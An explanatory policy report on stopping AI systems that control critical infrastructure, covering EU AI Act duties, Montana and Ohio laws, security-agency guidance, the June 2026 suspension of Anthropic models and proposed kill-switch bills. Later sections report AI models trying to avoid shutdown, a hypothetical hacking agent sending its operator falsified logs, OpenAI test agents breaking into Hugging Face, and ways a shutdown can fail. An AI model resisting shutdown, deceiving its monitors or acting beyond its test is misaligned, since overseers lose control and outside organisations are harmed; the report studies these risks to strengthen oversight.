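Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 2 covers systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) describes these safety components as ones whose failure may endanger health, safety or property and seriously disrupt the service. Chemical plants like the one in Yokkaichi are not on the list, although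 AI built into a machine or a medical device can be high-risk under another part of the Act.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is a safety component. The Act's definition includes any component whose failure endangers people or property, so the model that runs the fuel pump in the heating plant example probably qualifies. But the recitals, which explain the Act's purpose, describe safety components of infrastructure as systems that directly protect it but aren't needed for it to function. One example is a system that monitors water pressure. A supplier could argue that a model that sets the boilers every day is an operating tool and so falls outside the definition.

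Listed systems that pose no significant risk are also exempt, for instance because they only perform a narrow procedural task or prepare material for someone else's assessment. The supplier makes the initial judgement and must document it. An operator who is unsure should plan as if the Act applied, since a failure such as an overflowing tank does the same damage whether or not the system is exempt.

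### The stop function in Article 14

Article 14 is addressed to the *provider*, which is the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it or puts it into use under its own name. A utility that builds its own model is therefore a provider too. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
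- stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

The EU AI Act doesn't define "safe state" or set a time limit for reaching it. Read literally, the phrase refers to the AI system, not the equipment it controls, so a pump could keep running after the model had halted. That reading would defeat the purpose of Article 14, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A sensible provider would therefore specify what each pump and valve does when someone presses the stop button.

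The provider may not know enough about the site to design the fallback alone. A company that sells the same model to 50 heating plants can't know that one of them has six hours of oil in its day tank and a hospital on its network. Article 14 lets the provider build some oversight measures into the system and leave others for the customer to carry out. The contract should state who designs the fallback, because otherwise each side may assume the other has done it.

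Article 15 of the Act, on accuracy and robustness, comes closest to requiring a fallback. Under that article, robustness "may be achieved" through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. A plant with no other automation to take over from its AI model could perhaps still comply by other means.

### What Article 26 requires of the operator

Under Article 26, the *deployer* (the organisation that uses the system) must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. At Yokkaichi, operators phoned to ask whether they were allowed to stop the AI. If operators at a plant covered by the Act asked the same question, the deployer would have reason to doubt that it had given them clear authority.

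Article 26 also contains something like an entry criterion. If the deployer has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the provider and the national supervisory authority without undue delay and suspend use of the system. This criterion requires judgement, unlike an observable threshold such as a 10% forecast error, so two shift leaders with the same readings could reasonably decide differently.

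The Act imposes a duty to suspend the AI system but no duty to keep the service running. If the heating plant had no conventional automation left, the deployer could comply with Article 26 by suspending the system in January and still leave the town without heat. Duties to maintain supply have to come from other laws, such as the EU's grid rules. The Act also doesn't set conditions for ending the suspension.

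National market surveillance authorities enforce these duties, and a breach of Article 14 or 26 can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For smaller firms, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. A serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure must be reported to the authorities within two days of the provider, or in some cases the deployer, becoming aware of it.

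### The delay and the missing standard

Most of the Act, including these duties, was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May, the law firm Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported that the EU institutions had reached political agreement on the Digital Omnibus, which amends the Act. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). High-risk systems listed in Annex III, including those for infrastructure, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those built into regulated products have until 2 August 2028.

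The 2024 text exempts high-risk systems already in use on the start date from these duties until their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If the cut-off has moved with the start date, a private utility that installs a system in November 2027 could run it for years without having to meet Article 14. Infrastructure equipment often stays in service for decades, so the exemption may affect many plants.

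The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been drafting a standard, prEN 18229-1, on logging, transparency and human oversight. It was still a draft in November 2025, when the European Commission proposed the postponement and gave the late arrival of standards as a main reason. Once the Commission cites such a *harmonised standard* in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the corresponding parts of the Act. A buyer should check for that citation before accepting a supplier's claim of conformity. The standard's practical value will depend on whether it defines "a halt in a safe state" clearly enough for an engineer to test.

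Two international documents address part of this subject, though neither gives that presumption. Sharma and Pursiainen describe ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) as covering how to observe an AI system, transfer control of it, handle its reaction to uncertainty and verify that people can control it. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) discusses using non-AI safety functions, like the independent trip in a chemical plant, to keep AI-controlled equipment safe.

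### Montana's law without a shutdown duty

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly limits government. State and local authorities may restrict the lawful use of computing resources only where the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The Act also requires deployers to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure in whole or in part. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A plan prepared under federal requirements satisfies this requirement.

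The bill once required much more. An amended version, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), contains both the deleted duties and their replacement. Deployers would have had to:

- be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time"
- consider the disruption that a full shutdown might cause
- implement, test and annually review a policy with a fallback and a plan for continuing operations without the AI.

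None of this became law. The deployer doesn't have to test the policy or include a fallback in it. The deployer may write it after the system has started running, and the law sets no deadline.

Lawmakers made the same change in the definition of a compelling government interest. One example in the earlier list was ensuring that AI-controlled infrastructure could be shut down and returned to human control. In the final version, that example covers only ensuring that such a facility develops a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a Montana agency that wanted to require an off switch could still argue that public safety is a compelling interest. But it would have to defend the rule under a strict test, and the legislature had considered such a duty and removed it.

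Several published descriptions of Montana's law wrongly include a shutdown duty. *Right to compute moves forward in other states*, an article by the Mackinac Center, a Michigan think tank, says the law includes a shutdown mechanism and an annual review. The article also quotes a phrase about public health or safety that lawmakers had deleted, so it probably relied on an earlier version of the bill. The Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) still lists the bill as "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* correctly reports that the shutdown duty was dropped.

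Even the remaining duty may not cover every AI system that runs infrastructure. It applies only to AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, and Montana's act doesn't define "consequential decision". Colorado's 2024 AI law used the term for decisions about people, such as whether someone gets a job or a loan. If a court adopted that meaning, a model that opens a valve might not be covered. Montana's act also exempts AI that gives information or recommendations in natural language under a suitable use policy, and that exemption would probably cover a chatbot that advises control-room staff.

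The act names no agency to enforce the duty and no penalty for ignoring it. The Montana Code Annotated places the section containing the duty, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), in a chapter on "state agency actions affecting private property". The duty may matter most in court after an accident, where a missing policy could count against the company.

### Other states' bills

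In spring 2026, Montana's law was still the only one of its kind. *Right to Compute Explained*, an overview by Barkley and Chinault, who support such laws, listed bills in Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire as introduced. The New Hampshire bill did not become law, and Citizens Count's tracking page, *HB 1124 (2026)*, gives its status as "interim study". Gizmodo's *Right to Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US* also mentions a bill in South Dakota and one in Idaho that failed in committee.

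The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, as approved by a House committee, is slightly stricter than Montana's law. The operator would need a risk management policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, and the policy would have to conform to a recognised framework, not just consider it. The bill does not require the operator to be able to shut the AI down. Both texts cite an international standard numbered "4200", apparently a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the management of AI systems. Ohio's drafters seem to have copied Montana's final wording, including the error, so a state that wants to require a way to shut AI down would do better to start from the paragraphs deleted from Montana's bill.

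### Guidance from nine security agencies

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the most practical of the three texts. It is joint guidance from CISA (the US cybersecurity agency), its Australian counterpart and seven other agencies. *Operational technology* means the programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance has no legal force, and it states that anything done under it is voluntary.

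On emergencies, CISA and its partners recommend that operators:

- set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for example when the AI's output falls below performance or safety limits
- ensure that every process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual control
- add the new ways in which the AI can fail, and how to bypass or replace it, to their existing safety and incident plans
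- limit the AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop.

The guidance sets no thresholds of its own. Its few figures, such as a 25% reduction in downtime, come from a fictional example about generator maintenance. The lack of thresholds is understandable, because a safe limit for a gas pipeline would be meaningless for a traffic signal. But an operator could choose a threshold so loose that the plant never leaves AI control, and still claim to have followed the guidance.

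To help ensure that the fallback works when needed, the agencies also recommend that staff practise checking the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, so that they keep the skills to run the plant without it. They advise operators to ask suppliers whether a product can run without a constant connection to the supplier's cloud, and to specify in contracts when the operator can disable AI features. They also advise against letting large language models make safety decisions in such plants.

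### The three texts against the four elements

The table adds Montana's deleted wording, because it came closer to an emergency plan than the law that replaced it.

| Element | EU AI Act | Montana's law | Montana's deleted wording | 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entry criterion | Reason to think the system may present a risk | None | None | Operator sets thresholds |
| Exit criterion | None | None | None | None |
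| Service floor | None | None | Operations continue without AI; no level given | Critical operations continue; no level given |
| Operator authority | Trained people with authority to override and stop | None | Deployer can disable the AI; no role named | Roles defined by the operator; control over disabling AI features |

None of these texts sets an exit criterion for restarting the AI system. The heating plant's operator could restart the model while the tank gauge was still stuck. Only the EU Act would bar her from doing so, and only if she still had reason to suspect a risk. An operator can easily fill this gap by adding exit conditions to the plan that the guidance recommends.

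### When authority exists only on paper

A person can have the authority to stop an AI system but be unable to do so in time. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on frontier AI in critical infrastructure, distinguishes this nominal authority from effective control. It describes a "speed-oversight gap", in which a system acts faster than people can monitor, check and approve what it does. An operator who can't tell why the model closed a valve also needs longer to decide whether to reopen it.

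Speed is one obstacle to stopping an AI system, and another is that the operator may not realise anything is wrong. In one of the survey's scenarios, an AI assistant at an electricity grid gives advice based on manuals and incident reports. An attacker alters one of these sources, and the assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action. The operator is tired and short of time, and the advice looks like normal procedure, so she accepts it. She has full authority to refuse but sees no reason to, so a stop button would not help.

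The survey also finds a "principle-to-procedure gap". A rule may call for human oversight without specifying who escalates a decision, how to activate the fallback or how to isolate a suspect model while the service keeps running. Article 14 and most of the 2025 guidance are open to this criticism.

Thapa and colleagues synthesized published work, retaining 226 sources after screening and assigning 40 to the question of who has control. They point out that such counts measure how much has been written on a subject, not how often incidents occur. The objection is still hard to dismiss, because older automation has produced the same failure. In Ohio in 2003, the operators had the authority to disconnect customers but didn't know that they needed to.

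Thapa and colleagues propose judging a safeguard by its *detection-to-containment latency*, the time from the start of unsafe behaviour until someone has contained it, switched to a safe fallback or handed over control. This is close to the response time in the time condition, but it explicitly counts the steps an organisation adds, such as escalation and approval. In an invented case, a faulty model that controls the pressure in a heating network sends a command every 10 seconds, and each command raises the pressure by 0.02 bar. The pipes can take another 0.8 bar, so they reach their limit after 40 commands, or 400 seconds.

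| Step | Supervisor must approve | Operator may act alone |
|---|---|---|
| Notice and check the alarm | 60 s | 60 s |
| Work out what is wrong | 120 s | 120 s |
| Reach the supervisor and get approval | 240 s | 0 s |
| Take control | 30 s | 30 s |
| Confirm that the pressure is no longer rising | 60 s | 60 s |
| Total | 510 s | 270 s |

Both plants have a person in charge and a working stop button, so both could claim to have human oversight. But only the plant whose operator may act alone stops the rise in time.

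### Limits and timed handovers

Sharma and Pursiainen's answer is *bounded autonomy*, in which the AI may act freely only within limits that people have set and that it can't change. They argue that more autonomy is acceptable only if people can monitor and interrupt the system and take back control in time. Operators would choose among four kinds of oversight, depending on the task:

- **Human out of the loop:** the AI acts alone within fixed safety limits, for example to balance electrical loads within milliseconds.
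- **Human on the loop:** the AI acts, while a person watches and can take over. This suits steady operation.
- **Human in the loop:** the AI can't act until a person approves. This suits decisions with severe consequences, such as how to restore a failed service.
- **Human in command:** people set the goals, limits and escalation thresholds, especially in a crisis that the AI was not trained for.

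A plant may use several of these at once and move between them. Human in the loop resembles advisory-only mode.

If the heating network's local controller limited pressure increases to 0.01 bar every 10 seconds, the time to hazard would double to 800 seconds, and even the plant that needs a supervisor's approval would have almost five minutes to spare. The limit has to be in the controller, not the model, because a faulty model might fail to apply it. However, the network would also respond half as fast when the town needs more pressure.

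A handover also needs a deadline and a default action if the deadline passes. For instance, the conventional automation could take over automatically if nobody has confirmed taking control within 270 seconds. The plant can time handovers in drills and base the deadline on the slow ones, because a deadline set at the average would be too short for about half of all shifts. Sharma and Pursiainen's paper is conceptual and reports no handover times, so it supports the approach but doesn't show how well operators would perform.

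Limits and deadlines protect much less against bad advice that looks reasonable. Requiring approval gives the grid operator in the survey's scenario a chance to refuse the switching action, but she approves it. Thapa and colleagues want explanations that help an operator decide by showing how uncertain the AI is, where its information came from, which limits its advice would break and what fallback is available. Where engineers can define in advance what is unsafe, an independent check that blocks unsafe switching, whoever ordered it, would be more reliable. For other decisions, a utility could slip wrong recommendations into simulator training and count how many its operators approve.

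## Shutting off a model at its source

Even a plant with well-chosen limits, practised handovers and staff with clear authority can lose its AI layer when nothing is wrong on site. Many AI layers depend on a model that runs on the supplier's computers. The supplier can switch that model off for every customer at once, and a government can order it to. The US government gave an order with this effect in June 2026. Legislators have since proposed standing powers to order such a stop, popularly called a *kill switch*.

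### An order about foreign nationals

The order concerned Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US company Anthropic's most capable models. They are two versions of one model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Fable 5 was available to the public with safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted and was available only to selected users.

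On Friday 12 June, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its employees. It withdrew both models from all customers in response, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

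Americans lost access too because Anthropic had no quick way to sort users by nationality. The company said that blocking only foreign persons was not technically feasible at short notice, according to Mayer Brown's legal analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Suppose an engineering firm's 300 employees, 12 of them foreign nationals, all use the model through the same internal tool. The supplier sees requests from one account and can't tell who typed them. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough either, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

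The government feared that hostile users could *jailbreak* Fable 5, or get around its safeguards. According to press reports summarised by Mayer Brown, a US company had warned senior officials that researchers could use such a method to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic replied that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow technique that amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws it saw in a demonstration were minor and already known, and other public models could find them too.

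Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes an unnamed senior official who blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic had also resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Both sides had an interest in their own version, and the public accounts don't establish how dangerous the flaw was.

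The order's legal basis was also in doubt. The Commerce Department relied on export-control powers over new technologies and over items that might reach foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown calls it novel to treat remote use of a model as an export, and points to three advisory opinions from 2009 to 2014 in which the department took the opposite view of cloud software. A customer with employees in Canada sued to have the order set aside. A plant that relied on the model would have needed its fallback long before a court could rule.

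### Eighteen days

The government restored access in stages.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 June | Commerce Department issues the order; Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 26 June | Department exempts selected partners; they may use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 stays off |
| 30 June | Department withdraws the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns on Anthropic's own platforms; work continues to restore it at Amazon, Google and Microsoft |

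Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that 18 days passed between the withdrawal of the models and the lifting of the controls. Most customers waited at least a day longer. Those who used the model through another company's cloud may have waited longer than that, as the trade outlet GovCon Wire reported that Anthropic was still restoring access there when its own platforms were back.

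According to Bove, over 100 US companies and federal agencies were the first to regain access. Admitting a hundred named organisations is much easier than excluding every foreign national from a service open to the public. A supplier could list its essential users by name in advance, so that a future order need not cut them off for two weeks.

The department dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Bove reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test its most advanced models before release. It would also work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for jailbreak severity and a shared response plan. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a new evaluation of the risk that the models would fall into the wrong hands.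 Neither side appears to have published a test that the models had to pass, so customers had no criterion for estimating how long the suspension would last.

Fable 5 also changed when access was restored. Some routine tasks, including coding and debugging, would now fall back to the older Opus 4.8, according to RANE's *Anthropic to Restore Access to Fable 5 AI Model* (2026). A company that had tested its software with Fable 5 in early June could not assume that the model would behave the same way in July.

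On 26 June another developer, again at the government's request, limited the launch of its new models to a small group of partners. Delaying a model's release is less disruptive than recalling it, because customers have not yet built anything on it.

### What infrastructure users are known to have lost

Infrastructure providers were among the selected users of Mythos 5, along with cybersecurity defenders and biology researchers, according to Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*. They lost access to the model on 12 June. Two weeks later, the government approved its return to a group of US organisations that, in Anthropic's words, "operate and defend critical infrastructure".

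Neither Anthropic's statement nor the legal and press coverage describes a power cut, a plant shutdown or an injury caused by the suspension. The coverage also doesn't show that either model was controlling equipment. Mythos 5 was known mainly for its cybersecurity abilities, so some of these users may have lost a tool for finding flaws in their own systems. That loss can delay repairs without interrupting the supply of power or water.

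National Law Review warned companies that had built Fable 5 into their systems to expect interruptions, and advised them to check model names, aliases, routing and fallback behaviour. Software that uses an alias such as "latest model" might have switched to Fable 5 when it came out, days before the order, without anyone at the company deciding to depend on it.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In June the government used a law written for exports to stop a model. On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill that would create a specific power to stop models. The bill would place duties on the companies that supply the most capable models, whereas the EU and Montana rules also cover organisations that use AI.

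The US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover a company that runs a qualifying AI system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A system qualifies if the computing power used to develop it would cost over $100 million at market prices. The Department of Homeland Security would update these definitions every year. A lawyer interviewed in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs* said few companies would reach the revenue threshold. The act would not cover a heating company that uses a model in its own plant.

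Covered companies would have to be able to:

- stop the model from running
- end all users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk
- shut the technology down.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. The Secretary would act through CISA, the cybersecurity agency, and consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million of damage. They also include sabotage of a shutdown instruction, an AI hiding its abilities or actions from monitors, and an AI pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

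The company would have to carry out the order, preserve the model and its records, and notify users "to the extent practicable", though the bill doesn't require notice before the stop. Violating the emergency provisions could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day. At the higher rate, a company that had just reached the revenue threshold would owe a year's revenue from the technology after 25 days.

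A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but the order would stay in force. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would count as rejected. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. The bill gives customers no such right of review and sets no expiry date or end condition for orders. California's emergency orders for robotaxis, by contrast, end after a period that the official must set.

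### What would count as an incident

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the sponsors' announcement, describes a power over systems that "can cause catastrophic harm". The bill is narrower because it requires an incident to have already occurred. But its definition of an incident includes concealment and unintended goals, so the Secretary could still act before anyone was hurt.

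The June jailbreak probably would not have qualified, because the government feared that people would misuse the model, and most of the bill's definition concerns AI that acts against its developer's or operator's intentions. The bill also does not change export-control law, so the Commerce Department could still try to use it again.

The bill may also not cover new models at first, because its revenue test, read narrowly, applies to each technology separately. On that reading, Anthropic would not have been covered for Fable 5 until 2027, since the model came out in June 2026 and earned nothing in 2025. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions, and even without an update it might count all of a company's related models as one technology.

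The bill was still in committee in late August, when PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* listed it as H.R. 9917. No later report of a vote has appeared, and an analysis published in mid-November still treated it as a proposal.

### Two other proposals for a switch

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but leave its use to the company. On 16 September, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

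California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an executive order on 18 September that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to state law, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The order did not require a kill switch. In 2024, Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down promptly.

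The resulting recommendations would let state officials halt a model immediately, given compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passes. They would then investigate each case. Developers would have to show they can shut their models down, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

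| | Who decides | Trigger | How a developer can challenge it | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June directive | Commerce Department | Risk that the models reach foreign military intelligence | Lawsuit | When the department withdraws it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident has occurred | Petition, then appeals court; the petition does not pause the order | Not specified |
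| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's judgement that the system is out of control | Not needed | When the company decides |
| California's recommendations | State officials | Imminent catastrophe or serious risk of lost control | Court review, with a possible temporary injunction | Once the imminent danger has passed |

Only California's version, of the four, has an exit criterion, but it doesn't set a minimum level of service for the organisations that depend on the model.

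Saxena reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, published on 26 November, that Newsom wanted legislators to pass the necessary law within 30 days, before he left office. The legislature was not due back until 7 December. At the start of December, neither California nor the federal government had a kill-switch law, and export controls were still the only tool that had stopped a commercial model.

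### Clear authority or a dangerous power

Supporters argue that officials should settle who may stop a model, and how, before they need to stop one. In Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Brad Carson, who leads an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that no company should release an advanced model without a dependable way to turn it off. Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill this year because AI agents are already breaking into other companies' systems. Anthropic objected to the June order but said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a transparent and fair process set out in law. The June episode strengthens the supporters' argument, because the government had no such law and improvised.

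Critics worry about who would control the switch. The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* calls the Trump administration's control over it the bill's "catch". Earlier in 2026, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the department use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The public record doesn't show that this dispute caused the June order. But a company in a dispute with the government has reason to want narrow grounds for a shutdown and a quick court review, and the AI Kill Switch Act would leave a shutdown order in force for at least as long as the review takes, unless a court intervenes. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, call it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would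 be justified.

A switch can also give false assurance. Some advanced models have already tried to avoid being shut down, according to Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill*. And a company can only stop the copies of a model that it controls.

For infrastructure, the most serious objection is the sudden loss of services that depend on the model. The AI Kill Switch Act directs the department to consider this risk when it writes the rules, along with gentler measures that include slowing the model down, disabling one capability, and moving dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version. Final rules that required that last measure wherever an earlier version is safe would address much of the objection. In June, Opus 4.8 was available throughout.

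### Where a stop can act

A government that wants to stop an AI system must choose at which level to intervene. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), points out that each level has its own "intervention owner", who is technically able to carry out the stop but may be neither the system's developer nor its owner. A stop at any level can be narrow or broad. The table combines this analysis with measures from the AI Kill Switch Act and the obstacles that Jeff Colgan and colleagues at Brown University identified. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own.

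| Level | Who can act | Narrow stop | Broad stop | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Supplier | Suspend one account | End access for all users | The agent has accounts that nobody knows about |
| Model | Developer | Disable one capability | Stop the model everywhere the developer runs it | Copies run on other people's computers |
| Cloud and networks | Cloud and network companies | Block one internet address | Disconnect a whole site | One connection is overlooked |
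| Chips | Data-centre operator | Disconnect one chip | Shut down the data centre | The operator refuses or can't be reached |
| Electricity | Utility or grid operator | Hardly possible from outside the site | Cut the site's grid supply | Backup power takes over |

The right level depends on the incident. If a criminal is using a commercial model, the supplier may only need to close the account. If an agent has escaped from a test without the company noticing, several owners may have to act together. Feldgoise and colleagues say that whoever issues the order has to know where the incident originates, which effective measure is least disruptive, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. The June order failed on the second point because it required Anthropic to distinguish between users, which it could not do in time.

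Stops lower in the table tend to affect more bystanders. A data centre that hosts a dangerous agent may also host a utility's maintenance records or the software that schedules its pumps. If the data centre is shut down, the utility could lose conventional software because of an AI system it has never used. An owner who keeps the fallback in the same cloud as the AI layer may lose both in one stop.

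### Why cutting the power is slow

Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, doubt that US officials could quickly and legally cut the electricity to an AI system, even though software seems unable to resist this kind of shutdown. They focus on a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in a catastrophe that threatened civilisation.

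In their example, a mid-sized firm licenses a powerful model, adapts it for commercial hacking and runs it as an agent in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm falsified logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The developer can't switch the agent off because the licence gives it no control over the adapted version or the computers. The AI Kill Switch Act might not help either, since the firm would be well below the revenue threshold.

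To cut the power, someone has to find the right building. This is harder than finding where the model was trained, because running a model takes far less computing power than training it and can happen at many smaller sites. Backup power can keep a data centre running after it loses its grid connection, as happened in two recent events. A site with 24 hours of fuel may run for another day after a grid cut unless someone also switches off the generators. Officials would also have to establish who has the legal authority to order the cut.

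Colgan and colleagues conclude that if the companies don't act voluntarily, a court order is the realistic route and cutting grid power is a weak last resort. They concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work against an agent that can move to other computers faster than people can detect it and issue an order. Their conclusions apply to the United States. A country where the state owns the grid might act faster, though backup generators would be an obstacle there too.

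The paper uses the research organisation RAND's definition of *loss of control*, in which human oversight fails to constrain a general-purpose AI that acts by itself, with potentially catastrophic results. Colgan and colleagues distinguish this from misuse and ordinary failure, where a person or company is still in charge and can be ordered to act. If a heating plant's model misreads a gauge, that is an ordinary failure, and the operator can disconnect the model from the pump without anyone cutting power to a distant data centre.

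### A week to find the source

A shutoff switch is useless until someone knows which system to stop. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible. OpenAI made this public two days before the AI Kill Switch Act was introduced, according to TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* (2026).

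OpenAI traced the attack a week after it ended. Detection alone took far longer than the time condition allowed, so a faster shutdown order would have made no difference. The bill's 15-day reporting deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident. California's panel wants to shorten the state's deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, which would warn others sooner but would not by itself help a company notice what its agents are doing. Developers could trace attacks faster by logging every outside system their agents contact and comparing the log with a victim's records.

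It is also unclear whether the break-in would have been a covered incident, though supporters cite it as a reason to pass the bill. The definition excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the agents were taking part in a test. The department could argue that the exception ended when the agents left the controlled environment. The bill's text is dated 13 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its agents.

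The victim of such an attack can't wait for the model to be shut off at its source. A utility that finds an intruder in its network has to disconnect the affected part itself, whether the intruder is a person or somebody else's AI agent.

### A stop the owner cannot prevent

When a supplier shuts off a model, the infrastructure that relies on it has to switch to another operating mode. The infrastructure's owner can't delay the shutoff, check whether it is justified or be sure of any warning, but does control which mode follows and the conditions for returning to normal operation.

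Suppose the heating plant's model had run on a supplier's computers and stopped responding at 5:21 pm on a Friday in January. After 60 seconds, the plant would switch to conventional automation and supply water at 70 °C. A gauge fault would trigger the same mode, but a technician might repair it overnight, while a suspension like the one in June would last about 19 days. If the mode needs one extra operator on each of three daily shifts, the plant has to fill 57 extra shifts. The plant's plan therefore needs a staffing list for several weeks and enough fuel for less efficient operation.

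A second model can shorten the time in that mode, but it has to differ from the first in the right way:

| Fallback | Would have worked in June 2026 | Would fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Older model from the same supplier | Yes, if already tested with the plant | The order or outage covers all the supplier's models |
| Model from another supplier | Yes, if already tested with the plant | Both suppliers use the same failed cloud, or too many customers switch at once |
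| Model on the plant's own computers | Yes, unless it needs the supplier's permission to start | The plant's own computers fail |
| Conventional automation on site | Yes | Its sensors or equipment fail, or staff can no longer run it |

The last row is the only one that doesn't need a learned model, so the other three should be additions to it.

A silent substitution is harder to notice than a stop because, if the supplier redirects requests to an older model, the plant keeps receiving forecasts and the 60-second rule never applies. The software should therefore record which model version produced each answer and move the plant to advisory-only mode when the version changes unexpectedly. If the supplier doesn't reveal the version, the plant can send the same 50 test cases every hour and compare the answers with those it approved. This check takes few resources but won't catch every change.

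Some companies already ask for terms similar to a kill switch in their contracts with AI suppliers, according to TechTarget. An infrastructure owner could also ask for immediate notice of any government order, the right to stay on a tested version for a stated time, and access to an older model if the current one is withdrawn. No contract can override a lawful order, so these terms can only reduce the disruption.

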